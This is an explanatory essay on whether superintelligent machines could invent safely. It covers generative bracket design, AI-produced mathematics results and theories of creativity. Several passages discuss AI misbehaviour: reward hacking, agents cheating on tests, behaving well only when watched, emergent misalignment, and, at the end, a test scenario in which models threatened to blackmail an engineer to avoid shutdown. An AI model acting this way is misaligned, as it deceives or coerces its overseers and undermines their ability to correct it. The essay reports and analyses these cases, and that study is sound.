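# Whether superintelligent machines could invent safely for human benefit, and what limits on them would be wise

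## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. Some writers have hoped that such machines would work for people, inventing medicines, materials and devices that no human would have found. They add that machines patterned on human minds would be unlikely to become people's rivals. Engineers might pattern a machine on human minds by copying a brain, imitating how brains work, or training a system on what people have written and done. Whether the hope is reasonable and what limits would be wise depend on how machines invent and what can go wrong when they do.

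The opposing worry is that people will lose control of the creative process, and it was public by 2000. In April of that year, Bill Joy (2000) warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. In November, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) described alarm at "ceding control over the creative process to machines" in *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, though he used inventive programs at work and still felt in charge of them.

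The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians, observed in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that AI can now produce mathematical arguments that the person who prompted it cannot understand, verify or take responsibility for. A week later, the AI company OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which its staff had given about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. In November, an AI found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that ran to roughly 17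 million lines of code. No person could check that much, so a proof-checking program did, as explained in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

Inventing something involves picking a problem, saying what would count as a solution, coming up with ideas, checking them, and deciding what to do with the result. People can give up some of these steps and keep others. In OpenAI's case, people picked the problems and decided to publish, while the model came up with the ideas and a program checked many of the proofs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that three researchers who published a fast new algorithm in November credited AI with the main ideas but verified and simplified the work themselves. So "losing control" can mean anything from having help with ideas to publishing results that nobody understands.

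### The terms

The philosopher Margaret Boden set three conditions for creativity in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* An idea or artefact must be new, it must surprise people, and it must have value. Her examples of artefacts include steam engines and vacuum cleaners. Each condition needs some unpacking:

- An idea may be new to the person who has it, or new in human history. A pupil who works out an old theorem unaided is creative in the first sense only.
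- An idea may surprise because it was unlikely, because it fits a familiar style of thinking in a way nobody had noticed, or because it had seemed impossible.
- Value is the awkward condition for machines. A program that judges its own output needs its designers to state their values very precisely. Boden thought this was often feasible in science, where biochemists already used such programs to help design drug molecules, and much harder in art.

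Boden asked what computers can produce and set aside the dispute over whether they can *really* be creative. Many people would deny that they can, on the grounds that computers aren't conscious or that the credit belongs to the programmer. Boden's approach also works here, because a drug's benefits and harms to a patient don't depend on whether its designer was conscious.

An invention is a creative result that people can use, such as a steam engine, an algorithm or a new proof technique. A sonnet is creative but is not an invention. Superintelligence requires breadth as well as skill. A single system that outdid the best people at medicine, engineering, mathematics and negotiation would qualify, but a Go program that beats every champion does not, because it can only play Go.

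A robot is a machine that acts directly on the physical world, such as a computer-controlled mill that cuts a part from a block of aluminium. Software that only proposes the part's shape is not a robot. An agent is a system that pursues goals by choosing and carrying out a series of actions. The mill is not an agent, because it follows a fixed list of instructions. An AI system that plans and writes a proof is an agent but not a robot.

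The home-cleaning robot used as an example in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is both, and it also illustrates the last two terms, objective and alignment. Its designers want a clean house with everything in its place, and they train it to minimise visible clutter. The amount of visible clutter is its objective, meaning the number that a training process or a search works to improve, which may differ from what the designers want. Alignment is the match between an AI system's aims and behaviour and what people intend and value. A robot that shoves the mugs under a table gets the same score as one that puts them in the cupboard where they belong, but only the second is aligned in this small respect.

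### How a search invents

Machines do much of their inventing by search, generating many candidate ideas, scoring them and keeping the best. A bracket is a good example because it has few requirements and a computer can check them by simulation. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2023) describes a bracket that NASA needed for EXCITE, a mission to study the atmospheres of planets around other stars. It had to hold a 1.35-kilogram mirror assembly to the back of a telescope under loads of ten times gravity in one direction and three times in the other two. The bracket's target mass was 0.2 kilograms, and its lowest natural frequency, the slowest rate at which it rings when struck, had to exceed 100 hertz, partly so that vibration from the telescope's cooler would not set it shaking.

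A senior designer drew four versions over two days, and McClelland analysed them. Design software then produced two more in about an hour each, one for milling and one for 3D printing.

| Design | Mass | Lowest natural frequency | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 0.59 kg | 137 Hz | Can be milled |
| Human 2 | 0.18 kg | 37 Hz | Hard to mill; no shop quoted a price |
| Human 3 | 0.27 kg | 65 Hz | Hard to mill; no shop quoted a price |
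| Human 4 | 0.18 kg | 108 Hz | Cannot be milled or printed |
| Software, milled | 0.20 kg | 147 Hz | $1,000, three days |
| Software, printed | 0.20 kg | 177 Hz | $2,000, three weeks |

Suppose a search program starts with the four human designs as its first batch of candidates. It scores them by rejecting any below 100 hertz and preferring the lighter ones among the rest. Designs 2 and 3 drop out, and design 4 easily beats design 1. The program keeps the winner, or the best few, and creates a new batch by making many copies with small random changes (a thinner rib here, a hole moved there) or by combining features of two survivors. It then scores the new batch and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the best candidate may be better than anything in the first batch and have a shape that nobody drew. Programs that work this way are called evolutionary or genetic algorithms.

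But design 4 is useless, because no machine can make it. It won since the score left manufacture out. Written properly, with *x* standing for a shape, the problem is:

minimise mass(*x*), subject to frequency(*x*) > 100 Hz, stress(*x*) ≤ the material's limit ÷ a safety factor, and *x* being a shape that the chosen tool can make.

If that last condition were added, design 1 would be the best in the batch, at nearly three times the target mass. The search would still have a long way to go, but in the right direction. People control a search of this kind almost entirely through that one statement, and the search can produce designs that sacrifice anything the engineers leave out of it.

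NASA's software divides the permitted space into small cubes, calculates the stress in each, removes cubes that carry little load and that the cutting tool can reach, checks the result against the requirements and repeats. The milled bracket took 31 rounds, and its peak stress was 14.8 megapascals, against 103 in the third human design. The software still proposes, scores and keeps designs, but it does not breed a population, and it uses the stress calculation rather than chance to pick the next change.

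In *Evolved Structures* (2024), McClelland divides the work between the engineer, who defines the requirements and objectives, and the AI, which generates designs that comply. This works so well for brackets because the simulation takes little computing and the physics is well understood, so a good score nearly always means a good bracket. Few goals can be tested so easily and reliably. Even for brackets, the requirements can be wrong, and McClelland lists "garbage in, garbage out" among the pitfalls. In NASA's *Generative Design*, he adds that "the algorithms do need a human eye", because the software sometimes makes structures too thin.

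### Three questions

Arguments about inventive machines often conflate three questions: whether machines can invent, whether their inventions would benefit people, and which limits on the machines are worth their drawbacks. Showing that machines can invent would not answer the other two, as the mathematicians' quarrel with OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 showed.

Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports on an open letter in which twenty-five leading mathematicians accepted that AI had solved hard problems but questioned whether this benefits mathematics. Solving problems, they wrote, is only a proxy for conceptual understanding, and a flood of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. Whether AI helps or harms the field, they said, would depend largely on who controls it. In the language of search, they were saying that mathematics has used problems solved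 as its score, and that this score tracked the real goal, understanding, only while humans did the solving.

Others addressed limits. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI, as The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reported. Aaronson also wants human understanding kept at the centre of mathematics and AI companies pressed to pace their progress. But he called the demand that the companies leave open problems alone untenable, arguing that its supporters had given no reason why restraint would serve the public rather than mathematicians' careers, and that nobody could enforce it once ordinary subscribers had the same tools.

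Aaronson's test is a fair one for any limit. The limit has to remove some danger, and "nobody asked for this" does not describe one. AGMAI also asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The reported reason was that laboratories with private models could outpace everyone else and shut mathematicians out of their own subject. That is a specific harm, though one can doubt that it is large enough to justify the request.

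Judging a limit also means weighing the inventions it would prevent. Suppose NASA wants to avoid brackets with walls that are too thin. It could have an engineer inspect every generated design, or it could ban generated designs. Either rule would deal with the thin walls, but inspection takes some of an engineer's time, while a ban gives up weight savings that NASA puts at as much as two-thirds.

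### Three sources of harm

"Dangerous machine invention" covers at least three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

A search can find a solution that nobody wanted. A bracket that cannot be made is a harmless example, and a robot that hides clutter is a slightly worse one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. This happens without malice, because what the designers wrote down differs from what they meant. Dharna and colleagues argue that the same optimisation process produces both breakthroughs and exploits, so it is hard to prevent the exploits without losing some breakthroughs. This risk calls for limits on which ideas the search may pursue, and for checks on a solution before anyone relies on it.

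An invention can also be dangerous in itself, even if the search does exactly what its users asked. Kurzweil worried about microscopic robots that copy themselves out of control. Many such inventions are dual-use, meaning they can be used to help or to harm. A more efficient way of getting a virus into human cells, for example, might deliver a gene therapy or worsen a disease. A more exact objective would not prevent the harm, since it would only produce a more effective virus. This danger calls for limits on who may test the invention, whether its makers release it, and to whom.

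The last source is a machine that invents to pursue goals its makers did not choose. Such a machine might work around both a careful objective and a careful release policy, so the limits have to restrict what it can do itself, including its access to money, networks, laboratories and other machines.

The evidence for these sources is uneven. AI agents have already misbehaved in worrying ways, but Aaronson noted in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that so far they had done it to cheat on tests people gave them, not for "any strange goals of their own devising". Those incidents are therefore like the case of the clutter-hiding robot, though an agent that breaks rules to pass a test can still do real damage.

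It can be hard to tell from outside whether a robot that pushes toys under the sofa is pursuing a badly written score or has some purpose of its own for the toys. One test is to correct the score so that hidden objects count as clutter, then see whether the behaviour stops. If it does, the score was probably the cause. The test loses most of its value if the robot can tell when engineers are watching and tidies properly only then.

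## What machines have invented so far

Boden sorted creative ideas into three kinds, which help in judging how far machines have come. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, summarise them:

- *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
- *Exploratory* creativity finds new ideas inside an existing style of thought. Boden's name for such a style is a conceptual space, meaning the rules that fix what is possible in a field, such as the rules of chess or of tonal music.
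- *Transformational* creativity changes those rules, so that people can have ideas that nobody could have had before. Mathematicians did this when they dropped one of Euclid's assumptions about parallel lines and got new geometries.

Machines have combined and explored with great success. Whether a machine has yet transformed a field is in dispute.

### Combining familiar ideas

The mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly the same distance apart. He guessed that no arrangement does much better than a grid, which gives only slightly more such pairs than points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that do much better. Rambler's *ИИ опроверг знаменитую геометрическую гипотезу 80-летней давности* explains that the model borrowed a method from algebraic number theory, built huge lattices in spaces of many dimensions,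 and projected them onto the plane. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said the ideas were already in the literature but combining them took some ingenuity. Few geometers knew enough number theory to try this, and most believed Erdős was right.

An older example is Melvin, a program for designing quantum optics experiments that Mario Krenn and colleagues at the University of Vienna described in *Automated Search for New Quantum Experiments* (2016). An optics experiment is a layout of standard parts, such as crystals, mirrors and beam splitters. Melvin rearranged the parts, calculated the resulting state of the light, and kept the layouts that produced a state the physicists wanted. It also saved useful fragments as new parts for later layouts. Dharna and colleagues note that people at first dismissed some machine-proposed experiments of this kind as impossible, and that later work validated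 them.

### Exploring a style of thought

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn early to play the shoulder hit, a move against an opponent's stone, on the third or fourth line from the edge. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played one on the fifth line. David Silver, one of its developers, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players wondered whether the operator had misplaced the stone. AlphaGo won the game, and the move is now part of what Go players know. The rules of Go stayed the same, so this was exploration, though of moves that players had neglected for centuries.

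AlphaGo learned partly by playing against itself millions of times, keeping whatever worked and building on it. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games. Over 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then abandoned some of them for openings of its own, which professionals now study.

Computer programs are a less tidy space to search than Go, which has a fixed board and a clear winner. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that searches this space with a language model. The model is given a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one. A second program runs it and scores the result, and good programs go back into the pool. The language model replaces the random changes of an ordinary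 evolutionary algorithm, and because it was trained on a lot of code, its changes are more likely to make sense.

One test was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, in a grid three positions wide in every dimension. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. The model wrote only the rule for choosing which point to add next, and people wrote the rest of the program and the scorer.

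AlphaEvolve (Novikov et al., 2025) applies the same approach to whole programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, where the standard method from 1969 needs 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it rediscovered the best known answer about three-quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

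Persistence accounts for some of this success. The cycle double cover conjecture is that, in any network that stays connected when any one link is removed, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice. It had been open for about 50 years when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, running 64 copies in parallel, proved it in just under an hour. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom calls the proof short and elementary, and thinks someone could have found it in the 1980s. He guesses that people tried the natural approach, saw it fail and gave up, whereas the model kept trying small variations. The core ideas go back at least to a 1983 paper, which OpenAI's manuscript did not cite.

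### Has a machine transformed a field?

Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that agents built on language models can fill gaps between known examples, or go some way past them, but cannot yet drop or replace one of the assumptions that define a field. A language model learns from human writing how likely each next word is, and everything the agent does, including any new tool it writes for itself, is a sample from those probabilities.

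They allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. The exception is large because AI companies now train language models by trial and error on mathematics and code as well as on human text. AlphaGo Zero's openings show that trial and error can move a system away from human habits.

The best candidate for a transformation dates from late November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved a 1979 conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP, which says that some formulas are easy to write down but impossible to compute efficiently by arithmetic. A day later OpenAI showed that the least work needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers grows as *n* to the power 2.25, compared with *n* cubed for the method taught in school. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the new results share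 a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.

A single framework that settles several old problems looks more like a new style of thought than a lucky combination. But tensor geometry already existed, and the real test is what other people can do with the new version, which will take more than a few weeks to learn. Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that nobody has a good test for transformational creativity and that there may never be one.

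### What the machines did and what people did

Linear programming means finding the best value of some quantity under simple constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies every nutrient. The constraints define a many-sided shape, and a best answer lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, the classic way to find it, moves from corner to corner along the edges, so its speed depends partly on how many edges it may have to follow.

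Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that the walk never needs more steps than the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. For a cube, this correctly gives 6 − 3 = 3. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more steps than Hirsch's limit. That left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some fixed polynomial in the two numbers is always enough. OpenAI's model disproved it in November by constructing shapes whose longest walks grow faster than any polynomial.

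In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the optimisation researcher Huiberts accepted the result without reading the proof, because it had been certified by Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Huiberts expects little practical effect. The number of dimensions of the smallest new shape is reportedly a 1 followed by ten billion billion zeros, and real simplex software uses tricks that the conjecture does not cover.

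The linear-programming algorithm that OpenAI released with it is closer to an invention in the ordinary sense. The number of arithmetic steps it takes depends only on how many variables and constraints the problem has, whereas earlier methods with a guaranteed time limit may need more steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, adds that the same batch of papers settled both problems that Kalai had put to large online collaborations of mathematicians, in 2010 and 2015. Those groups had not solved either.

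How much people contributed to these two results is unclear. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) says that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do, how much computing it used or how far researchers steered the work. *AI #189*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company's earlier mass release had an average budget of three hours of computing per question and solved 90 of the top 500 open problems.

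Other teams have been more open:

- **Minimum spanning trees.** The fast November algorithm whose three authors credited AI with the main ideas is by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, and the AI was OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. The algorithm finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it does not rely on random choices. That combination had been an open problem for decades.
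- **The KLS conjecture.** This 1995 conjecture says that the best flat cut through a convex body is never worse than the best curved cut by more than a fixed factor, however many dimensions the body has. *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) describes how Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang of Microsoft Research had AI agents explore more than 100 approaches while they discarded the bad ones. The agents found a useful criterion. The researchers then noticed that they could apply it repeatedly, each time sharpening the previous bound, and showed that the errors add up to a fixed limit.
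- **The Riemann hypothesis.** Anthropic's Levent Alpöge worked on the proof for six weeks with an unreleased Claude model, according to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilled jockey on a very fast horse. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports.

The KLS work is the most informative of these because Microsoft also ran the agents without people, on a similar budget, and those runs failed. This is some evidence that human judgement still helped in 2026. But the work covers only one problem, and OpenAI's single-prompt results suggest that machines can solve many others without further human help.

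*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong until the physicists found errors in their own solutions. Because the physicists chose questions with definite answers, the test measures skill at solving problems more than skill at finding problems worth solving.

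OpenAI also used a general-purpose model, GPT-6.2, to design proteins meant to bind to five chosen targets, with specialised biology models helping to supply sequences and pick candidates (*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, 2026). In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). That success rate is useful if a laboratory can test many candidates at once, but the same rate would be useless for mathematical proofs without a way to tell which ones were correct.

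### Why cheap checking matters so much

In July 2026, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns rules that turn some numbers into others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a rule has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches space around each point. The conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can always run the rule backwards. CzechCrunch's *Další důkaz, jak AI překonává lidský mozek* (2026) prints the counterexample, which turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into these three numbers:

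- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The rule's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from that output which point it came from. Anyone can check this by hand in a few minutes, although nobody had found such a rule in 87 years. The mathematician Abhishek Saha thought some human insight must have guided the search, because trying every possibility would not have worked.

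*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) argues that AI discovery has moved fastest where checks are formal, automatic and need few resources, as in code, algorithm design and theorem proving. Such checks let a search discard thousands of bad candidates without human review, and they provide the score for training a better model.

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in its code, but a person still has to check that the code matches the paper. In September, OpenAI released a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but not the one in the paper.

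Inventions take much longer to check in medicine. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a 12-week trial with 71 patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. The amount of air patients could force out after a deep breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

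The result is encouraging, but the groups were small, the margins of error overlapped, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug works. A faster model could propose many more molecules in the meantime, but it would not shorten the time patients' lungs take to respond.

Some research has no decisive check. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that thinks up machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes the papers. The team picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage and sent three papers to a conference workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold. The team judged that none would have met the main conference's standard, and was unsure whether such systems could make great conceptual leaps.

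Peer review is also noisy. In an experiment at another conference, human reviewers scored 66% on a measure of agreement where coin-flipping would score 50%. A search that used reviews as its score would partly select for luck.

New concepts are even harder to score. Cao and Yang consider a concept worth having if its definition and all the solutions that use it are together shorter than the solutions without it. The concept should also make it possible to solve some problems that were previously out of reach. Zero and entropy pass this test easily. But the comparison covers every problem to which people will ever apply the concept, and nobody knows most of those problems when the concept is invented.

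Confirming a claim can take a very long time, even when it is testable in principle. Dwarkesh, in *Michael Nielsen*, gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. Critics replied that the stars should then appear to shift over the year. They do, but astronomers didn't measure the shift until 1838. A search that dropped every idea without early confirmation would have dropped his theory.

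### The objection that output is not enough

Some philosophers think that judging machines by what they produce, as this section has done so far, misses what creativity is. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, borrows an example from Berys Gaut. An oyster can make a new and beautiful pearl, but nobody calls the oyster creative. Brainard argues that creativity also takes agency and curiosity, and compares two carpenters who build equally fine dollhouses. One follows a plan from a library book. The other works it out along the way, partly to see what she can make, and Brainard considers only her creative.

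Brainard argues that ChatGPT fails this test because it does nothing until someone tells it to and does not care what it learns. Its sonnet in praise of cheese did not show that it likes cheese. Brainard concludes that AI "can create, but it cannot be creative".

Brainard's argument is about the models of mid-2023, and part of it is out of date. It relied on GPT-4's inability to work through intermediate steps and criticise its own drafts, which current agents do routinely. The point about caring holds up better, because a model can produce more reasoning without wanting to know the answer.

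Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that generative AI does not overcome the oldest serious objection to creative computers, which is that they strictly follow rules. Following rules does not rule out creativity, since some human artists create that way. But Thomson-Jones holds that rule-bound work is creative only when an agent does it, and that generative AI merely models some functions of agency. How much this matters depends on the product. A program that simulates a chess player really does play chess, whereas one that simulates a storm produces no rain. Inventing is like chess in this respect, because a drug can work even if the program that designed it only models an inventor. Art may be different, because part of what people value in a poem is that somebody meant it.

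*Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?* (Zeng, 2026) sets a more practical standard that does not require consciousness. A creative machine must notice what is wrong in a situation, intervene, observe the consequences and revise its view of the problem. In NASA's bracket problem, a search guided only by its score would keep the light design that no tool could make, while a machine that met Zeng's standard would learn from the failed attempt to make it and add the missing requirement that the design can be made.

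The philosophical objection therefore mostly doesn't matter to someone who only wants the invention, and Brainard accepts that people can often get the same goods without creativity.

The lack of an explanation does matter when people want understanding. Brainard cites AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins very well without explaining why they fold as they do. The Navier-Stokes proof has the same drawback so far. Mathematicians had hoped that work on the problem would give them new tools for understanding fluids, and so perhaps better models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft. The proof is 166 pages long, and James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Rewriting the proof may make it easier to understand.

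Curiosity also affects which inventions get made. In nearly all the cases above, people chose the problem. That is enough when people already know what they need, such as a cure for a particular disease, but it won't produce an invention that nobody has thought to ask for.

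## Whether a machine patterned on human minds would share human aims

In his 2000 essay, Kurzweil imagined a thousand simulated scientists and engineers, each with a thousand times the memory of a human inventor and thinking at least a thousand times faster. Their inventions would include ways to make themselves more intelligent. If they became a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, he wrote, an hour would bring a century of progress. He did not see this as an "alien invasion", because the machines would emerge from human civilisation and their intelligence would derive from ours.

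The century figure depends on the millionfold speed-up. A mind running a million times faster than a human does a million hours of thinking in an hour, which is about 114 years. At a thousand times human speed, it does about six weeks. At that speed, the thousand inventors of Kurzweil's first example would together do about 114 years of one person's work every hour, but a century of human progress takes the work of millions of people.

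Faster thinking would not speed up experiments either. To an inventor who thought a million times faster than a person, the 12-week rentosertib trial would seem to last about 230,000 years. Kurzweil's figure is therefore more plausible for mathematics than for medicine.

Kurzweil conceded serious dangers, such as governments or extremist groups releasing trillions of undetectable microscopic robots to monitor people's thoughts or even control them. He asked how anyone could be sure that intelligent robots would remain "our faithful servants, or even our friends", but didn't really answer. He proposed ethical standards, technological "immune systems" and law enforcement as remedies, and was optimistic that they would work.

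Part of his optimism came from a second idea, that people would merge with the machines. He pointed to cochlear implants for deaf people and brain implants for Parkinson's disease, and expected microscopic robots to make brain implants ubiquitous by 2030, without surgery. If that happened, there might be no separate group of machines to worry about. But highly capable AI has arrived well before any such implants, so for now the hope has to rest on the machines' human origins. Written out as premises, that argument is:

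1. Engineers build the machine from human patterns.
2. A machine built from human patterns has human-like aims.
3. A machine with human-like aims makes inventions that serve people.

Kurzweil never set out the argument this way, and his question about faithful servants suggests he would not have called it a proof. The argument's strength depends on whether the engineers start from a particular brain, from how brains work in general, or from human records.

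### Copied brains

Copying a brain would mean scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. Nobody has done this for a human, but the economist Robin Hanson has worked out what an economy of such copies might look like. The first premise would be true by definition. The second premise would be about as safe an assumption as it could be when the copy first started running, since an accurate copy of an inventor would have the inventor's tastes, loyalties and grudges.

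Those would be one person's aims, though, and they might not last. People's aims change even when their circumstances change much less than a copy's would. A copy would have no body to feed and might never grow old, and its owner could pause, duplicate or delete it.

Kurzweil's inventors would also rewrite their own thought processes, and each revision would alter the mind that made the next. Suppose each revision preserved 99% of the original values that remained. After 100 revisions, only about 37% would be left if nobody corrected the losses. Values can't really be measured in percentages, but the example shows how changes too small to notice individually can add up.

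One reply is that a mind that cares about something has a reason to avoid changes that would make it stop caring. A devoted father would refuse a pill that made him cleverer but indifferent to his children. This does work against drift, but only if the mind can predict how a change will affect its values. The father might well take the pill if he knew only that it would make him cleverer.

Speed makes it harder for anyone else to catch the problem. If the copies ran a thousand times faster than people, they would live through almost two years while a supervisor was away for 16 hours. At a million times human speed, they would live through 114 years between hourly inspections.

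### Brain-like designs

A brain-like design borrows the way brains work without copying any particular person. Kurzweil's examples included neural nets, highly simplified simulations of neurons and their connections. He expected scientists to have largely reverse-engineered the brain by 2030, so his simulated inventors would have imitated it much more closely, but they too would have been models of human thought in general.

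The second premise is weakest here, because engineers can imitate the brain's abilities without imitating human motives. AlphaGo Zero was a neural network whose only objective was to win at Go. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recalls that as late as 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could ever be made to understand human values. Seb Krier of Google DeepMind has noted that it was unclear how to teach those values to a system like AlphaGo Zero.

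The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one the system pursues for its own sake. A chess program shows why this is plausible. The program looks ahead, scores the positions it could reach and picks the move with the best score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will try to lose, but it will look ahead just as well as before.

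Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and want to act on them. That might happen, but it would be reckless to count on it, since many intelligent people do things they know are wrong.

Bostrom's thesis, however, is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. In a copied brain, ability and motive would be so tangled that nobody might know how to copy one without the other. So the thesis refutes the claim that an intelligent machine *must* share human aims, but it leaves open whether a particular way of building machines usually passes those aims on. Experiments can partly answer that question, and present systems offer a good deal of evidence.

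### Systems trained on human records

Today's language models first learn from human writing, in a stage called pretraining. Developers then train them to be helpful and well behaved, and to solve problems that a computer can grade. Kurzweil predicted that machines would read most of the world's literature and websites by 2020. He thought they would use this reading to spot market opportunities, and did not foresee that much of their intelligence would come from it.

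Training on human writing seems to have given language models something like a human character. Anthropic's Claude models express joy after solving tricky coding tasks and distress when users badger them. One told staff that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, such human-like behaviour appears to be the default rather than something developers must work to instil.

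Some researchers find this very reassuring. In Transformer, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that pretraining produces a model that understands human values "fairly innately", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that models inherit a wide range of human-like motivations from pretraining. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), an essay first written for colleagues at Anthropic, considers whether the model Claude 3 Opus or a median human should have its considered values carried out. evhub calls the choice close and would probably pick Claude, but is very worried about the alignment of future models.

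Understanding human values is different from having them. A con artist needs to understand very well what people care about. Human writing also expresses many different aims. To predict it well, a model has to be able to continue the speech of a murderer as well as that of a nurse, and later training then has to determine which character users will meet.

That choice can be easy to upset. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 experiment in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write computer code with security holes. The model became immoral in general. It suggested that a bored user try some expired medicines, and it named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a follow-up, training a model to use 19th-century names for birds made it behave like a 19th-century person, including in its views about women. Nobody had set out to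 change either model's aims. Both characters were human in a sense, so patterning a machine on human records does not ensure that it will have good aims.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced a similar effect deliberately in *Model Spec Midtraining*. After pretraining, they trained models on documents describing how the models were meant to behave, and then trained them all on the same examples of good conduct. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. If so, a developer who checks only the final stage of training won't know what a model has learned from it.

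### Whether training in good character carries over

The best-known failure occurred in a fictional test scenario in which a company planned to shut down an AI system. In one version, Claude had the goal of serving American interests and read emails showing that Kyle, who was arranging the shutdown, was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. One wrote in its reasoning that this could count as blackmail, but that it could not serve American interests if it no longer existed.

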